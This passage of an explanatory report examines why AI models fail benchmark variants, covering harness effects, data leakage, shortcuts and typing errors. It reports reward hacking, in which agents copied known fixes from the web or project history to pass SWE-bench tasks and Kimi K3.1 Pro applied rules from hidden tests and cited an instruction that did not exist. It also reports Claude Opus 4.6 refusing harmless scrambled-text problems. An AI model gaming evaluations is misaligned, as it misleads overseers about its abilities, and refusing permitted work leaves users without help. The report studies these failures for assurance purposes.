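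The two hardware studies had conflicting results on the effect of errors in the reported position of the robot's hand. Cui and colleagues found no effect on average, even with errors of several centimetres, and concluded that the models used vision to locate the arm. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a change described in nearly the same way reduced success to 39% of its normal level on average. Both studies included OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the difference.

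Where the error enters may matter. When Cui and colleagues fed 2-centimetre errors into the arm's controller, OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Spatial tasks fell from 96% to 47%, although the same errors did no harm when only the model received them. This explanation is uncertain because Chen and colleagues describe changing the model's input. Until someone runs both versions side by side, "robust to position errors" is too vague a claim to put in a safety case.

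### The harness as part of an agent's surroundings

A software agent's surroundings include its harness, which determines what the agent can remember and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, shows how much the harness can matter. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people needed.

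In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also discarded the oldest messages once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the old messages with summaries, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

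*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from the chip maker NVIDIA in which the same model reached 85.1%. The agent can write a small program that simulates the game, use it to predict the result of each action, and correct it when a prediction is wrong. The agent also has a searchable long-term memory. Furgale and colleagues call their comparison with the 13.3% score only indicative, because the two evaluations had different budgets. In a cleaner test within their own harness, with GPT-5.5 as the model, replacing the memory system with plain text files lowered the score from 50.2% to 38.4%.

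The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard harness by arguing that identical conditions make comparisons between companies fair. By September it was also publishing a second score, from a harness that uses the memory features each company designed for its models. On the semi-private games, which are separate from the public ones, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Depending on the reasoning setting, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness but never fell below 96.7% in the adapted one.

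In November, GPT-6.2 reached 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness.

Comparing scores from different harnesses therefore misrepresents the progress between models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in the standard harness, and comparing that with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in the new harness attributes the harness's effect to the model. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

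A new harness changes an agent's surroundings substantially. A person who forgot all their reasoning after every move would also play badly, so the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores is not comparable to the drops measured on benchmark variants. In their reliability tests, Rabanser and colleagues made small changes to an agent's surroundings, such as renaming a tool parameter or reordering data fields.

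## Why can a model master a new, hard benchmark and fail its variants?

A benchmark may no longer be new to a model released months after it. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. DeepSWE had been public for almost five months by then, so the model may have had practice on its tasks during training. MaxxBench, which contains changed versions of those tasks, came out only three days before the model, so K3.1 Pro almost certainly had no practice on them.

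Scores from models that finished training before a benchmark came out should therefore be kept separate from those from later models. A model's release date is only a rough guide to which group it belongs in, because training has two stages. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers teach it to follow instructions and use tools, often with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and successful behaviour becomes more likely. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. Its base may predate DeepSWE even if its post-training doesn't.

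A new benchmark can also consist of old problems. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, but its tasks come from bugs that open-source developers had already fixed in public, so even a model older than the benchmark may have seen the fixes. Some benchmarks change over time. Eight tasks were removed from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, for version 4.0, two of them because solutions had become public.

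### Test problems in the training data

Leakage is hard to prove from a high score, since a good model would score highly without it. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* introduced a more direct test. Qin and colleagues gave base models several solved examples and a benchmark question, then let the models keep writing after answering. A base model will usually continue with more questions in the same format. If it writes out other questions from the benchmark word for word, with their answers, it has almost certainly seen them in training.

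After solving one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, including their reference solutions and the original misspelling "examble".

Qin and colleagues counted a problem as leaked only if a single generated item contained the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing, but did not count paraphrases or working programs that differed from the reference solution. They applied this rule to four base models and 20 benchmarks, then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked problem marked wrong.

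| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval problems leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K problems leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| OpenBookQA problems leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GPQA-Main problems leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked problems marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

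ERNIE falls from first place to last. The strict rule makes false alarms rare, except on WinoGrande, where a model shown one sentence of a pair can write the other by changing a word. But the rule misses problems that a model remembers only roughly, so a rate of 0% does not show that the training data was clean.

The recalculated score is a lower limit on ability, because it gives no credit for leaked problems that the model could have solved anyway. ERNIE's score on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K fell from 91% to 17%, but only 20% of the problems could still earn credit. The model therefore solved about 86% of the problems that had not demonstrably leaked, compared with about 92% of those that had. If the unmatched problems were unfamiliar to the model, leakage added only about 5 points to its original score. The true effect is larger if some of them leaked in a form that the strict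 rule missed, which is possible.

Leakage can lower a model's score on variants when the model gives a memorized answer to a question that has changed. But the four benchmarks in the table are all more than two years old, so these results do not show how much of a benchmark leaks in its first few months.

### Rules from tests the agent never saw

Hidden tests can leak too. Terminal-Bench grades agents with tests they cannot see while they work. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (3 November 2026), Schaeffer and Räuker report that Kimi K3.1 Pro treated rules from these tests as part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while Kimi K3 never did. When they edited a task file to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old one. The cause of this failure is unusually clear, because the model could not have learned the old rule from the task itself.

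Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attempt per task. In one setting, the models simply solved the tasks. In the other, the researchers wrote the start of the models' reasoning so that they would begin by listing their instructions. An AI judge then looked for rules that appeared in the hidden tests but not in the instructions.

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving tasks normally | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 tasks |
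| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 tasks |

One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and sets no limits on the voices. K3.1 Pro still listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. In another task, about beta radiation from food, it considered adding a correction to its calculation. It left the correction out, despite a concern about the physics, because of a prohibition it attributed to its instructions. The task contained no such prohibition, but the hidden test accepted the result.

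Some of these rules could be lucky guesses. Music textbooks give typical vocal ranges, for example, and asking a model to list its instructions may lead it to invent some. But Kimi K3 could have guessed in the same ways, and it produced far fewer matches. Even in the normal setting, where the counts are small, a sign test gives a probability of about 2% or less that a split this uneven would occur by chance.

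Because the two models have the same base, the difference probably arose in post-training. Maier reports that Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning for K3.1 Pro, across hundreds of kinds of task. If these included Terminal-Bench tasks or close copies, training would have rewarded the model for following the hidden rules. The experiments do not show that this happened, and Qin and colleagues describe their findings as signs of leakage.

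### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Leakage does more damage when a benchmark's tests are faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, mostly tests that reject correct patches.

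Some tests require details that the task never mentions. In one case, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a patch that does the same job under another name fails. Other tests check for features that the task description leaves out. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a system that solved every task except these would score about 84%.

A model that has seen the original fix can still pass such a test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One requires a parameter called "edit_only", which is missing from the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, which makes this kind of leakage very hard to prevent.

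OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original fixes or exact details of task descriptions. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks.

OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same method found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

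### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent with internet access can look up a fix it doesn't remember. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Usually it found the corrected code on the public web and reproduced it almost exactly. In 9% of all attempts, it searched the project's stored history, which still contained the later change that fixed the bug.

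In one task from another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 with the copy of the program installed on the test computer. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent worked out that someone had already fixed the bug, and it went looking for the solution.

Cursor then removed the old project history and blocked internet access, except to download required software packages. The table shows success rates before and after these changes.

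| Model and benchmark | Standard harness | Restricted harness | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max), SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Opus 4.8 (max), SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max), SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

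Retrieved fixes account for roughly 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points on SWE-bench Pro, but blocking the lookups lowered its score by only 14, so it could evidently solve most of those bugs without help. But on SWE-bench Multilingual, blocking lookups shrinks Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from about 15 points to 6, which removes more than half of the apparent progress between the two versions.

The restrictions may also have blocked legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, so the drops could overstate the effect of copying. Jain adds that agents looked for answers more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor's test images also predated a correction in which SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history. But Poolside, another AI developer, found the same problem on SWE-bench Pro. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* shows an agent reading the fix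 from a project's history, and Poolside removed that history from its own tests.

Researchers call this *reward hacking*, getting a high score through a loophole in the task or its grading. Models may learn to do this in training. According to NIST, developers have begun to encounter it as they use more reinforcement learning for complex work such as programming. An early training cutoff doesn't prevent it, because the agent finds the answer during the test.

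### Training for the style of a benchmark

In *benchmark-targeted training*, a developer might generate thousands of similar problems, train the model to use the expected answer format, or guess what the grader rewards. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three questions in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next question, but the second can often complete a familiar pattern.

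Such training can produce a real but narrow skill. The robot model trained on altered camera angles, for example, improved far less on new starting positions. Similarly, a coding agent could become very good at DeepSWE-style tasks and still miss a requirement that such tasks rarely include.

LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes possible signs of targeted training. Kimi K3 scored close to the strongest models of the time on coding, but on LatchBio's biology benchmarks it performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6. Its reasoning often referred to a "grader", even when there wasn't one, and devoted a lot of effort to guessing what the test's author wanted. The difference in scores is weak evidence by itself, because a model can be better at programming than at biology. The frequent attention to a grader is stronger evidence, and LatchBio had not noticed it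 in any other model.

A new problem can also resemble an old one by coincidence. Suppose a competition asks how many ways there are to cover a 2-by-10 strip of squares with ten dominoes. The author may have invented the question independently, but textbooks contain the same puzzle with other lengths. A model that remembers the textbook method will solve it easily, but that method may no longer work if a variant removes two squares from the strip.

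Nwadike and colleagues group such *near-duplicates* with leaked test problems, because both let a model answer from memory. Near-duplicates are harder to find, since a search for exact copies misses them and any count depends on how similar two problems must be. DeepSWE's tasks are new, but the task of adding an export command to an accounting program would have thousands of near-duplicates in public code, because many programs already have such a command. This familiarity helps a user who needs ordinary export commands. The score is misleading only when someone takes it as evidence that the agent can handle unfamiliar work.

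### Several rules that fit the same test

A model can fail on variants even if its developer has done nothing questionable. It may have learned a *shortcut*, an unintended rule that gives the right answers on the training and test problems. *Underspecification* means that those problems don't determine which of several rules the model has learned.

Suppose a model trains on thousands of stock questions like the pharmacy's. Every question gives the number of boxes first, then the vials per box, then the daily use. At least three rules would fit them all:

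- **By position:** multiply the first two numbers and divide by the third.
- **All stock:** divide the total number of vials by the daily use.
- **Usable stock:** divide the number of vials that the ward may use by the daily use.

| Question | By position | All stock | Usable stock | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five boxes of 24 vials, six used a day | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Five boxes of 24 vials, eight used a day | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
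| Six used a day, five boxes of 24 vials | 1.25 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Five boxes of 24 vials, six used a day, one box kept in reserve | 20 | 20 | 16 | 16 |

All three rules would score 100% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions like the first two. Adding more questions with the same structure, or writing a completely new set, would not tell the rules apart. Changing the order shows that the first rule is wrong, but only the reserve box distinguishes the second from the third.

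The rule a model learns can depend on training details unrelated to the task. Nwadike and colleagues cite experiments in which the same kind of network, trained on the same data, learned either a brittle solution or one that generalised, depending on the training settings. Real language models rarely follow a single rule this neatly, but the robots that repeated a movement regardless of the instruction came close to doing so.

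### How typing errors disturb a model

Benchmarks usually consist of carefully edited text, while users make typing errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined what such errors do inside a model. They misspelled 10% of the words in questions from four benchmarks, either by replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. For comparison, they added fillers such as "um" and "you know" to other copies of the questions.

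Qwen3.5-9B's score on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with wrong keys and to 56.9% with swapped letters, but only to 84.0% with fillers. Zhu and colleagues trace the difference to how models divide text into tokens. A familiar word like "melted" may be a single token, while "meltde" may break into several unusual fragments. A calculation called *attention* determines how much weight the model gives the other tokens as it processes each one. The fragments received a disproportionate share of that weight, leaving less for the numbers and words that mattered.

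To test this explanation, Zhu and colleagues intervened in the models' calculations on 100 GSM8K questions with typing errors, restoring the attention pattern from the original question, the original words, or both. For Llama-3.1-8B, the errors had lowered the score by 34 points. Restoring only the attention lowered it further, restoring only the words recovered 56% of the loss, and restoring both recovered 71%. Restoring both also helped Mistral and Gemma, but did not clearly help Qwen. Typing errors thus seem to damage both the words a model receives and the way it weights them. The samples were small, so the exact percentages are very uncertain.

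Another experiment separated the effect of broken words from that of longer text, but it gave weaker support. Llama scored 66.2% with harmless padding and 64.2% with wrong keys that made the text equally long. On 500 questions, a 2-point difference could easily be chance. Llama scored 68.2% on questions with swapped letters, higher than on the padded ones, even though these questions broke into about as many fragments.

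The results for GPT-5.4 are surprising, because reasoning made the drop larger. The table shows average scores over the four benchmarks.

| Model | No errors | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

With wrong keys, GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 with it. Reasoning doesn't always have this effect, since Claude Opus 4.5 became slightly more robust to damaged words when it reasoned. Reasoning may have failed to help GPT-5.4 because some questions had lost essential information, though that wouldn't explain why it made the results worse. Damaged numbers contributed most to the failures on GSM8K. A reader can repair "meltde" but can't recover a price if an error has changed one of its digits.

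### What each cause predicts

These causes can occur together, but each should produce a different pattern of failure. In the table, "fresh problems" are new problems of the same style and difficulty. The last column shows whether a model that finished training before the benchmark came out should have the same weakness. The final row covers the alternative explanation, that the variants are simply harder.

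| Cause | Fresh problems | Reworded problems | Changed requirements | Older models affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked problems and answers | Lower score | Little change if the problem is still recognisable | Lower score, often with the old answer | Only if the problems are older than the benchmark |
| Recall of hidden tests | Lower score | Little change | Lower score, with old rules still applied | No, unless the tests were public earlier |
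| Benchmark-targeted training | Little change | Lower score if the style changes | Lower score if training did not cover the change | No |
| Near-duplicates | Lower score if the new problems have no close relatives | Little change | Lower score if the old method fails | Yes |
| Answer lookup | Lower score if no answer is online | Little change | Lower score if the agent copies the old fix | Yes, if they search for answers |
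| Shortcuts | Little change | Lower score if the wording breaks the shortcut | Lower score if the shortcut ignores the change | Yes |
| Damaged words | Little change | Lower score with typing errors | Little change | Yes |
| Harder variants | Little change | Little change | Lower score | Yes |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's rule-following on Terminal-Bench fits only the second row, because neither a shortcut nor a harder task would supply the specific contents of a hidden test. The Alice problem suggests shortcuts, because GPT-4 could do the separate steps but still failed with certain numbers. Lookup explains much of the change in Cursor's experiment, which changed only access to the answers, not the problems.

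Rewriting the code barely lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified, even though OpenAI had found extensive leakage in the benchmark. We would expect this from the table, because a remembered fix often still works after someone has tidied the surrounding code. Scores can therefore hold up on reworded problems even when a benchmark is badly contaminated.

The drop on MaxxBench fits six of the eight rows. Typing errors did not contribute, and lookup is unlikely because Datacurve never sent its solutions to the original projects. K3.1 Pro's recall of Terminal-Bench rules makes leakage from DeepSWE more plausible. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost almost as many points, so a fault specific to Kimi cannot explain most of the drop. If models older than DeepSWE dropped equally, leakage and targeted training would probably not be the main causes, leaving near-duplicates, shortcuts and harder tasks.

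## Is the gap closing as models improve?

Some results so far suggest that the gap is closing. GPT-5 lost less than a point on reworded school mathematics, o4-mini handled typing errors and padding well, and a 2026 robot model beat its 2025 predecessors on the same altered scenes. Results from broader comparisons in 2026 are more mixed and depend on the kind of change and on how often a model has to succeed.

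### Scrambled mathematics problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered 60 AIME problems in 13 ways and gave them to eight models. One of the mildest changes puts "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others spell every word backwards, alternate the letters of two different problems, or write the text into a grid that the reader must follow in a zigzag. The answers stay the same, and every prompt except those with double negatives explains how to recover the original text.

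GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3% on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. The five open-weight models did much worse, with average falls of up to 54%, and some solved no problems when the change split words into single letters. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The same switch reduced Qwen3-30B's score from 16% to about 1%.

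All eight models handled double negatives and substituted words fairly well, so the difference between them comes mostly from heavy scrambling. A person would need pen and paper to undo that scrambling, so it is hardly a small change. Memorisation may also have helped the strongest models. The problems were public before GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, and scrambling a problem doesn't change its answer, so a model that recognises the problem after unscrambling it can give the memorised answer.

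Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on one type of grid and solved none of the problems, so many of its attempts probably hit the limit. But Qwen averaged only 13,000 tokens on the column grid, so the limit can't explain most of its failures.

Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mainly because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers matters for safety because an operator can see a refusal and take over, but may not notice a wrong answer.

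GPT-5.4 was resilient to the scrambling, but ordinary typing errors lowered even its score far more. Unlike scrambling, which preserves every character, a typing error can destroy one.

The open-weight models were smaller than the leading commercial ones, and most dated from 2025, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of age or training. Romanou and colleagues tested size more cleanly by running three sizes of Qwen 3. Under the most harmful word-level change, the 4-billion-parameter model lost 9.3 points, the 8-billion model 8.5 and the 32-billion model 7.5, so making the model eight times larger removed only about a fifth of the drop. Padding caused drops of 7.2, 16.5 and 5.4 points, in the same order, with no steady trend.

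### Easy questions, asked again and again

A model that rarely fails may still fail too often for a task it must get right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, layout or details but need the same skill.

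How the team chose the questions affects what the scores mean. In May and June, the team kept an original only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It kept a variant only if at least one model in the panel, which had grown to seven, failed it. Four people also tried each original without calculators or other tools, and the team removed a family if fewer than three of them solved its original. A final audit for ambiguity and wrong answers removed another 115 families.

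Questions that every panel model always answered correctly are therefore missing, so the scores understate how well models do on easy questions in general. The selection may also have favoured OpenAI slightly. The panel had three models each from Google and Anthropic but only one from OpenAI, so questions that expose weaknesses typical of Google's and Anthropic's models were more likely to be selected.

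Kelly and colleagues then asked 18 models each question six times. The *family score* estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each. The top five models were right in 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. The table compares earlier and later versions of three models, with each pair at the same reasoning setting.

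| Model | Single attempts correct | Family score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% |

This is better evidence of progress than the scrambled mathematics, because the questions were new and each comparison is between models from the same company. All three gains in family score exceed the margin of error, though Gemini's does so only narrowly. Fewer refusals account for only about 2 of the 24 points Claude gained, since Fable 5.1 lost 4.5 points to refusals and Fable 5.2 lost 2.5.

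However, the table doesn't show a drop from originals to variants. Among the top 12 models, originals and variants differed in difficulty by at most 4.5 points, as expected, since the team wrote both from scratch and selected both for causing failures. The family score measures how reliably a model answers a group of similar questions that it probably wasn't trained on.

This measure also has no human baseline, because no one asked people to answer whole families of problems four times. On the final set of original problems, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' rate.

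### Are the failures independent?

A perfect family requires four right answers to each of four questions, or 16 in total. If answers were independent and each was right 97% of the time, this would happen in 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of cases. The top five models' 85.8% should be compared with that figure, not with the 89% (0.97⁴) expected for four right answers to a single question. A family's score is the product of its four questions' pass^4 estimates, and these scores are averaged over all families. The measure is strict. If a model gives 23 correct answers out of 24, six for each question, its score for that family is C(5, 4) ÷ C(6, 4) = 5 ÷ 15, or 33%.

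| Assumption | Expected family score for the top five models |
|---|---|
| One answer per question, all independent | 89% |
| Four answers per question, all independent | 61% |
| Four answers per question, only the questions independent | 83% |
| Measured result | 85.8% |

The models do far better than 61% because their failures cluster on particular questions, so fewer families contain a failure than if the failures were scattered. To account for this, the third row takes each model's measured chance of answering one question correctly four times in a row and raises it to the fourth power. The result is close to the measured score, so a model that fails one question in a family is only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others.

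Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. A model that lacked a skill, such as counting overlapping objects, would instead tend to fail whole families that need it. But the failures are not all random, since on average about half of the shortfall in family scores comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, even though reviewers had found it clear and consistent with the others. Models answered that variant wrongly in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three questions together led to 11 wrong answers. This is discouraging for assurance, because success on three versions of a task gives little information about a fourth.

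People's sense of what is easy doesn't help much in finding such cases. Among the originals before the final filtering, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and language, while the models showed the opposite pattern. Among the final originals, those that all four people solved were no easier for the models than those that only three solved.

### Agents improve faster than their reliability

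An agent has more opportunities to go wrong than a model answering one question. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench's customer-service tasks and on GAIA's general-assistant tasks, which often involve searching the web or reading attached files. They repeated the tasks with faulty tools, altered interfaces and reworded instructions, and calculated the capped ratio of accuracy under disturbance to normal accuracy for each.

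The following figures are calculated from data on the 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which accompanies the study and combines the two benchmarks.

| Disturbance | Average ratio | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tools | 0.97 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Changed interface | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Agents thus coped better with broken tools than with reworded customer requests. A plausible explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that a failed tool usually returns an error that prompts the agent to try again, while an agent gets no such signal when it misunderstands a paraphrase.

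A ratio, like a mean drop, can hide gains and losses on individual tasks that cancel out. It also doesn't measure how capable the agent is. The least accurate agent in the tracker solved 16.7% of its tasks, yet its ratio for faulty tools was 1.00.

The study's main finding is that accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of model releases while reliability improved only a little. Its overall reliability score averages robustness, consistency between runs, and how well an agent predicts its own failures. The tracker's table shows the same pattern if we compare the five least accurate agents with the five most accurate.

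| Average score | Five least accurate agents | Five most accurate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Robustness to all three disturbances | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Robustness to paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Reliability had less room to improve because it started closer to its maximum, but it also closed less than half of its distance to 1, while accuracy closed about two-thirds of its distance to 100%. The better agents did become more robust, as the loss from disturbances roughly halved, from 10% to 5%. Most of that improvement came from handling faulty tools and changed interfaces better, and the loss from paraphrases shrank by only about a quarter.

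The slow growth in overall reliability also owes something to how the study measures consistency. For a task with success rate p,

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency, the same as one that always succeeds. If a better model solves that task half the time, consistency falls to 0 even though the model is more capable. An operator may prefer the predictable failure, but this part of the score can't show whether small changes to a problem make newer models fail more easily.

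The formula above, from the final paper, corrects the one in the February preprint, which scored every task with mixed results as zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored no better than one that succeeded half the time. Rabanser and colleagues also closed several loopholes that let agents reach the GAIA answers, including a file on the test computer and copies of the benchmark online. The main finding held after these corrections and the addition of newer models. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

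The tracker covers only models before Claude Opus 4.8, so its results don't contradict the gains in *Humanity's First Exam*, where nearly all the models are newer and none uses tools.

### Where longer reasoning helps

Kelly and colleagues tested 21 models at several levels of reasoning. Raising the level from low to the highest tested increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's family score from 35.3% to 67.6%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's from 63.1% to 80.5%. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with almost no reasoning and 44.7% at the high setting. The low setting was enough to produce more than three-quarters of that gain. The benefit varied even between similar models. Gemini 4 Neon did as well at the low setting as at its highest, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 18 to 20 points lower at the low setting.

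Nearly all of Gemini 4 Carbon's improvement was outside vision:

| Type of task | Low reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and step-by-step procedures | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

A model can work through the steps of reversing a list or counting letters and check them, but if it has miscounted the mugs in a picture, further steps may only build on the wrong number. Consistent with this, an AI judge attributed 73% of all wrong answers to errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Nobody checked all these labels by hand, and the judge, Claude Fable 5.2, was one of the models under test. But a second AI judge from another company chose the same cause in 84% of cases and found almost the same share of visual errors.

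Scores on vision tasks can improve without longer reasoning. The family score on these tasks rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the newer model used about half as many reasoning tokens per question across the exam. Better perception probably explains the gain, but OpenAI could have changed many other things between versions.

Some failures on text problems also persist when models reason. Typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score more when it reasoned than when it didn't. In 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. The models in these tests were already reasoning at their highest settings.

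Long reasoning may interfere with later work. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated, unscrambled mathematics problems in one prompt and scored only the last answer. All five open-weight models were less accurate on the last problem when they had to solve others first, while the commercial models held up better. In the open-weight models whose internal calculations the researchers could examine, the middle and late layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems. This is consistent with the idea that old reasoning interferes with new work, but the researchers didn't test whether removing this attention restored accuracy, so they haven't shown that it causes the errors.

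### Does practice on variants carry over?

Developers could also train models on altered problems. This helps with the same kind of change, but a safety engineer needs to know whether it also helps with changes left out of the training. The most direct evidence comes from the robot experiments, where training with altered camera views helped far less when the arm started from a new position, and not at all when the arm was badly calibrated.

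Trends in agents support the same conclusion, though less directly. Researchers at Princeton University report that newer models give better estimates of their own confidence and break fewer safety rules, but are hardly more consistent. They take this as a sign that developers improve the qualities they deliberately target, and that other qualities don't improve automatically. Developers rarely disclose enough about their training for others to check this.

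Neither *Humanity's First Exam* nor the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* trained any language model on its variants, so their results can't show why the newest models do better. GPT-5.4 might be good at unscrambling text in general, or it might have been trained on similar ciphers.

*Humanity's First Exam* will allow a partial check, because the team has published 28 of its 136 families and kept the rest private. If future models improve only on the public families, they will have learned particular questions. If they improve equally on both, the skill carries over to new questions of the same kinds, but this won't show whether it carries over to new kinds of task, because the private families contain none. For a stricter experiment with the scrambled mathematics problems, researchers could train a model on substituted words, reversed text and interleaved problems, then test it on grids. Giving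 a second copy of the model the same amount of extra training on unaltered problems would show how much of any gain came from practice with variants rather than practice with mathematics.

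## What must be shown about safety-critical software, and can tests show it?

The best models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly. Safety engineers can't judge whether that is good enough until they know what the software is for, what could go wrong and how often failure is acceptable. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes how engineers settle these questions for critical systems such as flight controls. The table applies the paper's eight steps to an autopilot that holds a set altitude, using some of the paper's examples.

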